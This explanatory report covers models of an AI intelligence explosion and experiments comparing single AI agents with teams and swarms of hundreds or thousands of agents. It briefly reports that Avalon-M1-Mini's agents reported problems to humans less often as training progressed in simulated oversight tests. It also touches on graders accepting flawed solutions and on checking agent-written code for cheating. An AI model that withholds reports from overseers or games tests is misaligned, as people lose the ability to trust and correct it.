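Training runs limit progress because they take time as well as chips. The largest take three months or more. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from one AI system to the next. In the simplest models, if r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a definite date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, and Ord shows that it couldn't happen even in theory unless the generation time shrank rapidly towards zero. A new generation every three months gives only four improvements a year, and their total is finite however large each one is.

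Progress could still be extremely fast. Ord describes a type of growth that would soon overtake any exponential but, unlike the vertical curve, would never reach infinity. For example, a quantity that squares itself every year would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. The standard equations exclude this possibility because they only let the rate of progress depend on a fixed power of A.

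The generation time also affects Chan and colleagues' 17-month example. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the third about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. From the third doubling on, each doubling would take less time than a full three-month training run, so developers would have to find many of the gains in shorter runs, in further training of existing models or in cheaper ways of running them. Chan and colleagues mention some of these workarounds but say it is unclear how much they can help.

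Automated researchers also need feedback on whether they are making progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a population of AI researchers confined to a datacenter would mostly get better at the tests it could run there. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. On SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed expects the gap to be much wider for running a company or designing a weapon, where the useful data comes from customers or opponents and doesn't exist until somebody tries.

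This argument applies more strongly to superintelligence in every field than to AI research. Automated researchers can change a training method, run it and see whether the model learns faster, all within a datacenter. A laboratory's research on algorithms could therefore speed up enormously while its models improved only slowly at negotiation or medicine.

### How near is self-sustaining progress?

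In *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the point at which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Drawing on their analysis, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research are still below the necessary threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam is more doubtful and tentatively estimates that today's feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

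These judgments may be closer than they sound. If the loop's strength doubled every year, it would close a tenfold gap in just over three years. A firmer answer would require figures that AI companies mostly keep private, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) tries to get further with public data. Tadepalli replaces the single return r with two, both of which have to be above 1 for an explosion to happen:

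efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1%, the research that a chip can do on tasks AI can already do rises by η percent, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. As before, σ measures how well tasks can substitute for one another.

Improvements in efficiency and capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks, with too little for each. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen without full automation if the share of tasks that people keep shrinks fast enough, even though it never reaches zero.

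He estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, and from data on how long research and software tasks take people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency he uses published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve on fixed tasks, which give a return of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws all the inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, 49% of the draws lead to an explosion.

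Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is not a forecast of whether an explosion will happen. His more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ about tenfold, so measuring it better would reduce the uncertainty more than measuring all the other inputs better combined.

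Both returns are also proportional to λ, and the central estimate for efficiency is only slightly above 1. If λ were 10% lower for copies than for the researchers behind the historical data, the efficiency return would fall to about 0.96, and progress would eventually slow down.

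## What do controlled comparisons of one agent and many show?

When a group of agents outscores a single agent, it has usually written more tokens, made more than one attempt, and let its members share what they found. To learn which of these advantages mattered, researchers can compare the group with two other setups that use the same model. In one, a single agent has to keep working until it has written as many tokens as the whole group. In the other, the same number of agents each try the whole task without communicating, and a selector picks one of their answers.

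Suppose an ordinary agent scores 40% on a test and a group scores 60%. If a single agent with the group's token budget scores 59%, nearly all of the gain came from doing more work. If that agent scores only 45% but separate attempts by single agents score 59%, most of the gain came from starting fresh several times. If neither method scores above 45%, dividing the task or exchanging messages must have helped.

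A comparison of one agent and many is fair only if both get the same computation budget. Counting only the tokens that agents write understates what a group uses, because its members also use computation to read each other's messages and files. And if the method for choosing among separate attempts often picks the wrong answer, those attempts look worse than they are, which makes the group look better by comparison.

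### Avalon-M1

Zarov and colleagues used all three arrangements to test Avalon-M1-Mini, their model that works as a company. They had trained it for 200 steps on tasks from 147 environments, including software projects, trading and scientific research. After each attempt, they added up what the whole company had earned and compared the total with those from other attempts at the same task. They then reinforced or discouraged everything the company's members had written by the same amount, without trying to work out who deserved the credit. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to about five during training, so dividing the work helped only if the company got more done before time ran out.

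They ran every arrangement on 14 tests. Averaging their published scores gives almost the same result for all three ways of spending more computation.

| Arrangement | Average score | Time taken, compared with the company |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | About 0.4 to 1.4 times as long on most tests |
| One agent that wrote as many tokens as the company | 55.9% | About 3 times as long |
| Eight separate attempts and a selector | 55.5% | About 1.8 times as long |
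| Company with up to eight hires | 56.3% | – |

On average, the company was hardly more capable than a single agent that did as much work, but it was much faster. The single agent had to write all its tokens in one sequence. The separate attempts ran in parallel, but the selector had to wait for the slowest and then read all eight.

The company's advantage varied widely between tests. On the 16 tests with percentage scores, it beat an ordinary single agent by a mean of 3.6 points and scored higher on 12. More than half of that gain came from two tests, JobBench and the olympiad proofs. Without them, the mean gain would be 1.9 points. The longer-working agent did just as well on the proofs, so JobBench, the test of professional work, is the better evidence that organization helped. The company scored 37.0% on JobBench, higher than both the longer-working agent's 33.0% and the score from separate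 attempts.

Coding scores did not consistently improve. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score fell from 48.3% for one agent to 41.6% for the company, while separate attempts scored 49.4%. On a hard set of SWE-Bench Pro problems, the score rose from 27.5% to 35.3% with two hires, then fell to 23.5% with eight. These scores look like fractions of 51 problems, so the difference between two and eight hires would be only six problems.

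Eight hires may have been too many. Companies with up to two hires averaged 56.7% on the 14 tests and those with up to four averaged 57.2%, both slightly more than the full-sized company. On long training tasks, coordination took up 12% of working time with one hire and 30% with eight. The large companies that scored best spent only 15–20% of their time on coordination.

Zarov and colleagues also put two other models into the same company. Nemotron 3 Super, which another developer trained from the same base model, did worse in the company than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, by a mean of 2.7 points. Inkling Small also did worse on 12, by a mean of 5.2 points. Neither had practised with the company's many tools for hiring and messaging, so they may have struggled with those tools rather than with cooperation.

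The same problem affects Avalon-M1-Mini in reverse. About 90% of the tokens in its training came from groups, and nobody trained an otherwise identical model only to work alone. Such a model might have been a stronger single agent, which would shrink the company's lead.

In simulated tests of oversight, the agents almost always refused harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios they reported problems to humans less often as training went on.

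### What happens when a group has to share one agent's budget?

A year earlier, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an "independent" group, the agents work separately and the system combines their outputs. In a "centralized" group, they report to a coordinator, and in a "decentralized" one they talk directly to each other. A "hybrid" group has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk to each other. The study tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts, tools and computing budgets were the same throughout, so the members of a group shared the budget that a single agent had to itself.

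The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralized groups scored 80.8% higher than the single agent, which would turn a score of 30% into 54%. Financial questions are often easy to divide, since one agent can look up a company's revenue while another examines its debts. On web browsing, decentralized groups scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of group scored between 39% and 70% lower than the single agent.

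Groups also struggled with tasks that required many tools. Learning and using 16 business tools takes many tokens, and each agent in a group had only part of the token budget. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* reports that groups were two to six times less efficient than single agents on such tasks.

By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents' errors multiplied 17.2-fold in independent groups, where nobody checked the work, and 4.4-fold in centralized groups, where the coordinator could catch some errors before they reached the final answer.

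Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that once a single agent scored above about 45% on a task, adding agents tended to make the result worse. This threshold is about whether to split a fixed budget among agents. Avalon-M1's result on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition is consistent with giving the whole budget to one agent. Its company raised the score from 91.1% to 98.9%, but it wrote far more tokens than the ordinary agent, and a single agent that wrote as many scored 100%.

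The 45% figure is still best treated as a rough guide, because the study's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results on data it had not been fitted to. The model was much better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of the combinations of task and AI model held back for testing.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With equal numbers of calls to the model, a three-stage team succeeded 1.5 percentage points more often than one agent on 134 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even when the team could use two to three times as much computation as the single agent, it only tied.

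### Anthropic's teams of up to 100

Anthropic tested much larger teams for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026. It gave teams of 1 to 100 agents 24-hour tasks, and Zarov and colleagues report that scores rose with diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, by far the biggest improvement came between one agent and ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

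By the end of a 24-hour task, 100 agents have worked 2,400 agent-hours and ten agents have worked 240. If their scores have converged by then, the extra 2,160 agent-hours produced the result sooner but didn't improve it. The improvement from one agent to ten is harder to interpret, because ten agents running for the same time as one do ten times as much work. The improvement might come from cooperation, or a single agent might have achieved the same in ten days.

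A company of agents has to spend time on setup before it gains speed, an effect Zarov and colleagues measured on a smaller scale. They gave Avalon-M1-Mini 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a report, then let it write the report without a time limit. The company did worse than one agent only at three minutes, when it spent much of its time planning and hiring. On EdgeBench, a set of open-ended engineering and research problems that run for up to 12 hours, companies with up to two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes. They finished only about one point ahead, and the company with eight hires never took the lead.

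### A game that only the team finished

The best evidence that communication can make a group more capable comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers gave identical agents the same task and a shared folder, with no manager and no roles. Each agent had to claim an approach no other agent had taken, and it posted its findings with evidence. It was to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing clearly better results from it, and even then to keep one variation of its own.

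One of Park and colleagues' tests was ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking computer games in which the player has to discover the rules, controls and goal without instructions, then clear six to ten levels. GPT-6 Astra now does this easily, so they used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which left room for improvement. On average over 25 games, a team of five agents cleared a whole game 8.0% of the time. When five agents worked separately, at least one cleared the game only 2.2% of the time, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team.

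Extra tokens don't explain this. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but separate attempts needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five to match its performance. But communication was a handicap at first, and separate attempts were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens.

The most striking result came from a game called LP85. A single agent failed to finish it in all 64 trials, but teams of five finished it in 65% of theirs. That gap is too large to be plausibly explained by bad luck. If a single agent could finish the game more than 4.6% of the time, 64 failures in a row would be unlikely, and at a 4.6% success rate, at least one of five separate attempts would succeed about 21% of the time.

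A single agent might also have finished LP85 if it had been allowed as many actions as the whole team. The benchmark limits how many actions an agent may take on each level, and each team member had its own allowance, so five agents could try five times as many actions as one and pool what they learned. The right test of ability would compare the team with a single agent given five allowances. The overall result also rests on few games, since teams of five finished only four of the 25. They got further than separate agents on 18 games and less far on seven.

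Longer projects give firmer evidence because the single agents had plenty of time. In one project, agents had to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT‑5.6 Sol agents worked for 96 hours. The best team produced a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best agent working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. In another project, agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles tightly into a rectangle. A team of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, and the best agent working alone scored 0.893.

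Teams did not always do better. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, two communicating agents did better than one attempt but no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment in which coordinating agents found more software security flaws than separate ones, but also searched more widely and used more tokens. In the areas both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

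### One large team or many small ones?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that 100 agents usually did better as ten teams of ten than as one team of 100. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, on 12 tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Every agent worked for 12 hours and could have its solutions scored automatically. Members of a team shared a forum, the teams worked separately, and only the best solution counted.

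Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. The gap was widest where single agents rarely succeeded. On a task of formalizing a difficult theorem, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Wang and colleagues also tested a single team of 100 on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. On each of those tasks, a single team scored lower with 100 members than with 64.

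They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N separate tries is expected to score

μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) measures how far the luckiest of N tries lies above the mean. It is 0 for one try, about 1.5 for ten and about 2.5 for 100. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. A team of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. The teams get fewer tries, but they start from a much higher mean.

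A single team of 100 gets only one try, so it can't benefit from getting lucky on one of several. It would need a much higher mean score than a team of ten to make up for that, and larger teams didn't reliably have one. The formula is approximate, since real scores often don't follow a bell curve, but on nine of the 12 tasks it correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would win.

Stronger models may have less to gain from working in teams. When Wang and colleagues switched to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, single agents already did well on the easier tasks and varied little from run to run, so teams could add little. On harder tasks, teams still clearly outperformed single agents.

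### Why do the results differ?

Software tasks are harder to split into parts than the finance tasks, where teams gained, but easier than the planning tasks, where they lost. Several agents can write code at once, but the pieces have to fit together. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) describes teams in which a strong model leads 2 to 16 workers running on a weaker one. Only teams with special guidance on planning improved steadily as they grew, and they gained just 2.2 points from two workers to sixteen. Beyond four workers, adding agents to write or check code mostly moved work from the strong model to the weak one.

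Those coding teams generally gained less on hard tasks than on easy ones, the opposite of what both Wang and colleagues and Park and colleagues found. A likely reason is that the agents in those two experiments could usually tell whether they were making progress. When one agent clears a level or produces a smaller program, the others can see that its idea works and build on it. On Terminal-Bench, agents often can't tell which half-finished solution is better. Park and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents without a reliable check gave in to a mistaken majority, or settled on a compromise between an expert's answer and a worse one.

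Checking also determines how well separate attempts do, so it affects both sides of the comparison. Kim and colleagues' independent groups did badly with no scorer to pick out the best result, whereas the separate agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment had one, which made them much harder to beat. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured the effect of checking by testing 13 models in groups of up to 30. As groups grew, the chance that at least one agent had the right answer rose by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting captured almost none of that gain. When the task was to make a rough numerical estimate, averaging the agents' answers reduced the error by only about 6%, because copies of a model tended to be wrong in the same direction.

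Context limits can favour either a single agent or a group. A single agent has everything it has seen in one place, while the members of a group have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. That is a serious disadvantage when every step depends on the ones before it. But a single agent's context fills up. Avalon-M1-Mini, for instance, had to replace its older notes with a summary whenever its context reached about 115,000 tokens. A group has several contexts, and an agent stuck on one idea doesn't have to hold the others back.

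Extra time helped a single agent much more in some experiments than in others. When Wang and colleagues let one agent work on the network task for 12 hours instead of 6, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours, at the same cost, scored 5.4 points more than one. Avalon-M1-Mini, by contrast, recovered about four fifths of the company's gain by working longer alone. This may be because Avalon's ordinary agent could stop as soon as it thought it had finished, so making it continue gave it a chance to find mistakes, while an agent that has already worked for six hours has probably used up its best ideas.

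Training also matters, though it is hard to say how much. OpenAI's Noam Brown told interviewers that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Avalon-M1-Mini's success in a setup that made two other models worse fits this account. But Park and colleagues got large gains from Sonnet 4.6 with only a shared folder and a page of instructions. Special training may matter most when agents have to hire, delegate and judge each other's work without a score to guide them.

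### Does a better structure help?

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks warned that adding programmers can slow a project down. To reduce communication overhead, he proposed organizing software teams like surgical teams, where one person does the central work and the others support them. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tried this with agents that build web applications in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*.

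They first varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 without changing how the group was organized. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, so they call eight the efficient size. This is limited evidence of efficiency, because tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent has less to do, and the measure doesn't account for the quality of the application. Total tokens rose across the whole range, so eight agents used more than one, and the experiment doesn't show that they built a better application.

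Wu and colleagues then organized their agents around a coordinator, which handed out the work, passed on results that others needed and assembled the application. On five applications, this team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents different roles. But the team used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. Its advantage over a single agent, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was small when both used about the same number of tokens. The team completed 85.7% of the functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, and took a third longer.

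Some groups have developed a similar structure without being told to. During training, Avalon-M1-Mini's chief executive increasingly hired a "Lead Engineer", who wrote much of the software while others tested and reviewed it. Plans that divided a program into components fell from 71% to 36% of all plans, while plans built around writing, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%. Other members read the lead's working record 15 times as often as each other's. Zarov and colleagues add that in Anthropic's tests, a team of 100 Opus 5.5 agents given only messaging tools formed two tiers when formalizing mathematics, with about a dozen agents directing the rest. Agents running the same model stayed in one tier on a task about a knowledge base.

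A manager doesn't always help, however. When Wang and colleagues had one agent in each team of ten assign the work, the teams did worse than those in which every agent chose its own. The effect of a manager may depend on what the team has to produce. Pieces of software have to fit together, so it helps if one agent knows the whole design. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, only the best solution counted, and a program could score them all. Teams benefit from trying different approaches to such tasks, and a manager that settles on one plan too early can prevent this.

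## What have groups of hundreds or thousands of agents produced?

Most of the largest groups of agents have worked on real projects, not in controlled experiments. They have produced a proof of a famous result in mathematics, a survey of how genes affect brain cells, hundreds of research papers and a working database. Only one project in the table clearly included a comparison with fewer agents on the same task.

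| Project | Agents and time | What people did | How the product was checked | Fewer agents tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof (OpenAI, September 2026) | About 10,000 at once; 88 hours | Chose the problem, assigned versions of it, passed findings between groups | A program checked a formal version | Not on this problem |
| Genes in mouse brain cells (OpenAI and partners, October 2026) | Thousands; 32 minutes | Supplied the data and the question | Experts compared reports without knowing which method had produced them | Yes, one agent |
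| alphaXiv research community (August–November 2026) | Number of agents unclear; 12 weeks | Chose models, general topics and budgets | Other agents reviewed papers and reran some of the code | No |
| SQLite database (Cursor, 2026) | Hundreds at once; four hours for the main comparison | Designed the group and supplied the manual | A test suite that the agents didn't know about | No clear comparison |
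| Open collaboration (Hugging Face) | More than 100; six days | Set the goal and built the shared workspace | A single target score | No |

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In units that make the fluid's density 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Viscosity makes this difficult because it tends to smooth motion out.

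The official problem allows a proof of breakdown to include a smooth outside force. A mathematician can therefore choose a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. For most such flows the force would become infinite too, which the rules forbid. The solution that OpenAI published is a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. The fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without that force. Mathematicians still don't know whether a viscous fluid can break down without an outside force.

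The proof looks correct. GPT‑6 Astra translated it into Lean, and the Lean version passed the automatic check. When the proof was announced, TechSpot noted that outside mathematicians still had to review the paper. Quanta Magazine later quoted Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, as saying he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". He is unusually well placed to judge whether the agents proved the right statement, although a comment to a journalist isn't a formal review. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

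The agents' basic approach came from human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy departed radically from the methods most of their colleagues were using. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, also relied heavily on their work. With help from several AI models, including OpenAI's, Buckmaster and Alpöge solved some closely related problems and announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. One of these problems was the breakdown of a fluid without viscosity under a smooth outside force. They had therefore come fairly close to the famous problem without a group of 10,000 agents.

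Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much the company knew of the pair's work. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before its researchers prompted their model. OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort, but says the rumour was only that two of the prize problems had been solved. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If a hint about the method reached the agents, they deserve less credit for the proof. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved can help a developer decide where to send thousands of agents, since it suggests that the problem is within reach.

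The agents spent most of their effort working rather than messaging each other. Those assigned to Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages while writing about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's estimate of how much people think, a person communicating at that rate would send about five messages in a working day. OpenAI limited communication by dividing the agents into groups and allowing messages only within each group.

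The Navier–Stokes proof was the best result of a broad search, in which OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that these would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. At the same price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI used the rest on the other open Millennium Prize problems and a few more, and the announcement reports only one other solution, to the breakdown of a fluid without viscosity.

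OpenAI's Noam Brown thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as the 10,000 used in the project, according to Understanding AI. He said OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the new model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

The percentage is hard to interpret because a project can need both a good model and many copies. Suppose one copy of the new model would have found the proof after several years, while 10,000 copies of an older model never would have. The new model would then deserve credit for making the proof possible, and the group for finding it in September instead of years later. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant something like this. He specializes in groups of agents, so he has no obvious reason to play them down, though praise for the new model does help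 his employer.

Nearly 100 agents, a hundredth as many as worked on Navier–Stokes, solved an open research problem about a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force. They took roughly 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. This was the closest thing to a smaller trial, but OpenAI had listed the problem among its "easier" ones, so the result doesn't show that 100 agents could have solved Navier–Stokes.

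### Thousands of agents and one gene each

The biology project divided its work more simply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery. In October 2026, OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used it to study data from millions of mouse brain cells in which researchers had disrupted different genes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that each agent took one genetic change, looked at how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The system then combined the findings into what the researchers call a "reasoning atlas".

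One of the leads concerned DCTN1, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting DCTN1 made cholesterol-producing genes more active. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells that couldn't transport cholesterol properly began making more of it. They also noticed that disrupting Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that work together to regulate cell growth, had different effects in certain neurons. Scientists still have to test these ideas in the laboratory.

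The agents finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that a person reviewing the same changes one at a time would need between a few months and a year. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of agents, because no single agent needed to be especially fast. If there were 2,000 genetic changes, a person working 2,000 hours in a year would spend an hour on each. An agent that spent the full 32 minutes on one change would be only about twice as fast, and would need 44 days to work through all 2,000 alone.

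The researchers compared the group with a single agent. On the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 scientific references and the group cited more than 700. Human experts who didn't know which method produced which report preferred the group's 75% of the time.

This is good evidence that dividing the work produced better reports than giving it all to one agent in one go. But neither figure measures how often the conclusions were true. A report with more references may be better researched or just longer, and experts can prefer a thorough report whose main idea later fails in the laboratory.

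It would also be useful to compare the group with one agent that studied the genes in turn, starting with an empty context each time. Each agent in the group had its own gene and little need to wait for the others' results, so the single agent should produce much the same reports, but it would take weeks. A hundred agents could do the same in about half a day. The large group seems to have been necessary for finishing in half an hour, but probably not for the quality of the result.

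### 936 papers from 35 laboratories

The alphaXiv experiment resembled a scientific community more than a single project. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers, let agents from 35 laboratories publish their own work, discuss it and check each other's results. Some of the laboratories had links to Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich.

Three news reports agree that there were 936 papers but disagree about the number of agents. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives almost 1,000 agents, while Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* and Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese news site, give 936. It would be a strange coincidence if the numbers of agents and papers were identical, unless the organizers counted one agent per paper, so it is safest to treat the number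 of agents as uncertain.

The laboratories chose the models and general topics and set the budgets. The agents formed hypotheses, wrote code, ran experiments and wrote up the results. They exchanged about 9,500 messages, about ten per paper, in 229 chat rooms, where they criticized each other's plans, reported failed experiments and withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. One laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers could rerun a paper's code on its original data, which exposed errors that weren't visible in the text.

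Two AI judges compared 202 of the papers with similar recent papers by people, without knowing who had written which. They gave marks out of ten:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty of the ideas | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance of the results | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead in rigour is much larger than the human lead in novelty, but it may also be easier for an AI judge to exaggerate. The judge may rate a paper highly for listing every check and qualifying every claim, since AI models tend to write that way. The verdict would be more convincing if human experts had reached it too.

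The papers did less well when their code was rerun. Soha reports that when serious criticisms led to a rerun, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. Papers that attract serious criticism are more likely than most to contain a mistake, so this doesn't mean that half of all the papers were wrong. If the 77 cases were all separate papers and every other paper was sound, about 8% would have had the wrong main conclusion. The true share could be much higher, since reviewers may have missed mistakes in other papers. Papers by people would have to go through the same test to show whether agents are less reliable. But the reversals do suggest that high marks from a judge who reads a paper can't replace running the experiment again.

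The agents' choice of topics was a more basic weakness. They often picked familiar subjects or small variations on existing tests, and tended to cite papers from their own group. This fits Thomas Wolf's worry that AI would be better at answering questions than at asking new ones. People also had to go through 78 new papers a week to decide which results deserved attention, and adding more agents would increase that work.

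The experiment covered only research that can be done on a computer, and the laboratories reported how much their own staff had intervened. There was no comparison group of laboratories whose agents worked in isolation, so it is hard to tell how much the shared website helped, and most of the 936 papers might have appeared without it. The clearest benefit was probably that agents checked papers from other laboratories, since they are less likely to repeat the author's assumptions, especially if they run on a different model.

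The agents within each laboratory may well have formed a collective, but this community as a whole isn't quite one, because the laboratories had no common goal beyond doing research. Each laboratory produced about 27 papers on average.

### Cursor's browser and database

Software projects need more coordination because the pieces have to work together. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch in early 2026. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

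Cursor then redesigned the group and tested it by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents worked only from SQLite's 835-page manual. They had no internet access and couldn't see the original program or its tests. Lin's team scored the result on millions of database queries with known answers, a test the agents hadn't been told about, and then read the code to look for cheating.

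Both the old and the new groups had planners, which split the goal into smaller and smaller parts, and workers, which wrote the code. With the same models and four hours each, the new groups answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, and the old groups 11% to 77%. All the new groups eventually reached 100%.

The difference was greatest when every agent ran on Grok 4.5, a model from xAI. The old group saved 68,000 changes to the shared code in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new group, but most of this work seems to have been wasted. The agents ran into more than 70,000 conflicts, in which one agent's changes clashed with another's, and the rate was still rising when Cursor paused the run. In the worst case, 1,173 agents had edited the same file. The new group had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and scored 80%.

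Many of the improvements were rules about who decides what. In the old group, two planners might unknowingly design the same part of the database, and one run produced three separate packages for handling SQL, the language of database queries. The new planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the project settled the same question. They recorded these decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciled any that conflicted.

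Other rules dealt with habits that cause little trouble in a small team. When two workers' changes clashed, each tended to overwrite the other's work or give up on its own, so Cursor assigned a neutral agent to combine the changes. When a file grew too large, the system stopped accepting changes to it until an agent had split it up. Agents were reluctant to change central parts of the program, even when those parts needed fixing, so Cursor let them do so if they left an explanation for the agents whose code would break.

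Better organization also led to a much smaller program. When Claude Fable 5 planned the work and Cursor's cheaper model, Composer 2.5, wrote the code, both the old and the new group eventually passed every test. The old group's database engine had 64,305 lines of code, while the new group's had 9,908. A program six times as long usually costs more to maintain.

The results also suggest that only a few members of a group need to be very capable. Using GPT‑5.5 for every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker produced similar quality for $1,339, including $411 for the workers. According to Lin, only a few parts of a large project, such as first dividing up the work, require the best available judgment. Once a strong planner has written detailed instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

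A newer model doesn't always make a better group, though. Cursor wanted to use GPT‑5.6 Sol, but its agents went into runaway spirals that the team hadn't seen with other models. Lin thinks the model reacted more strongly to the literal wording of its instructions, which the team didn't have time to rewrite.

The database is less of an independent achievement than it may appear. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training, even though they couldn't look at it during the project. The test also covers only whether queries return the right answers, not whether the database is fast or keeps its data when a computer crashes.

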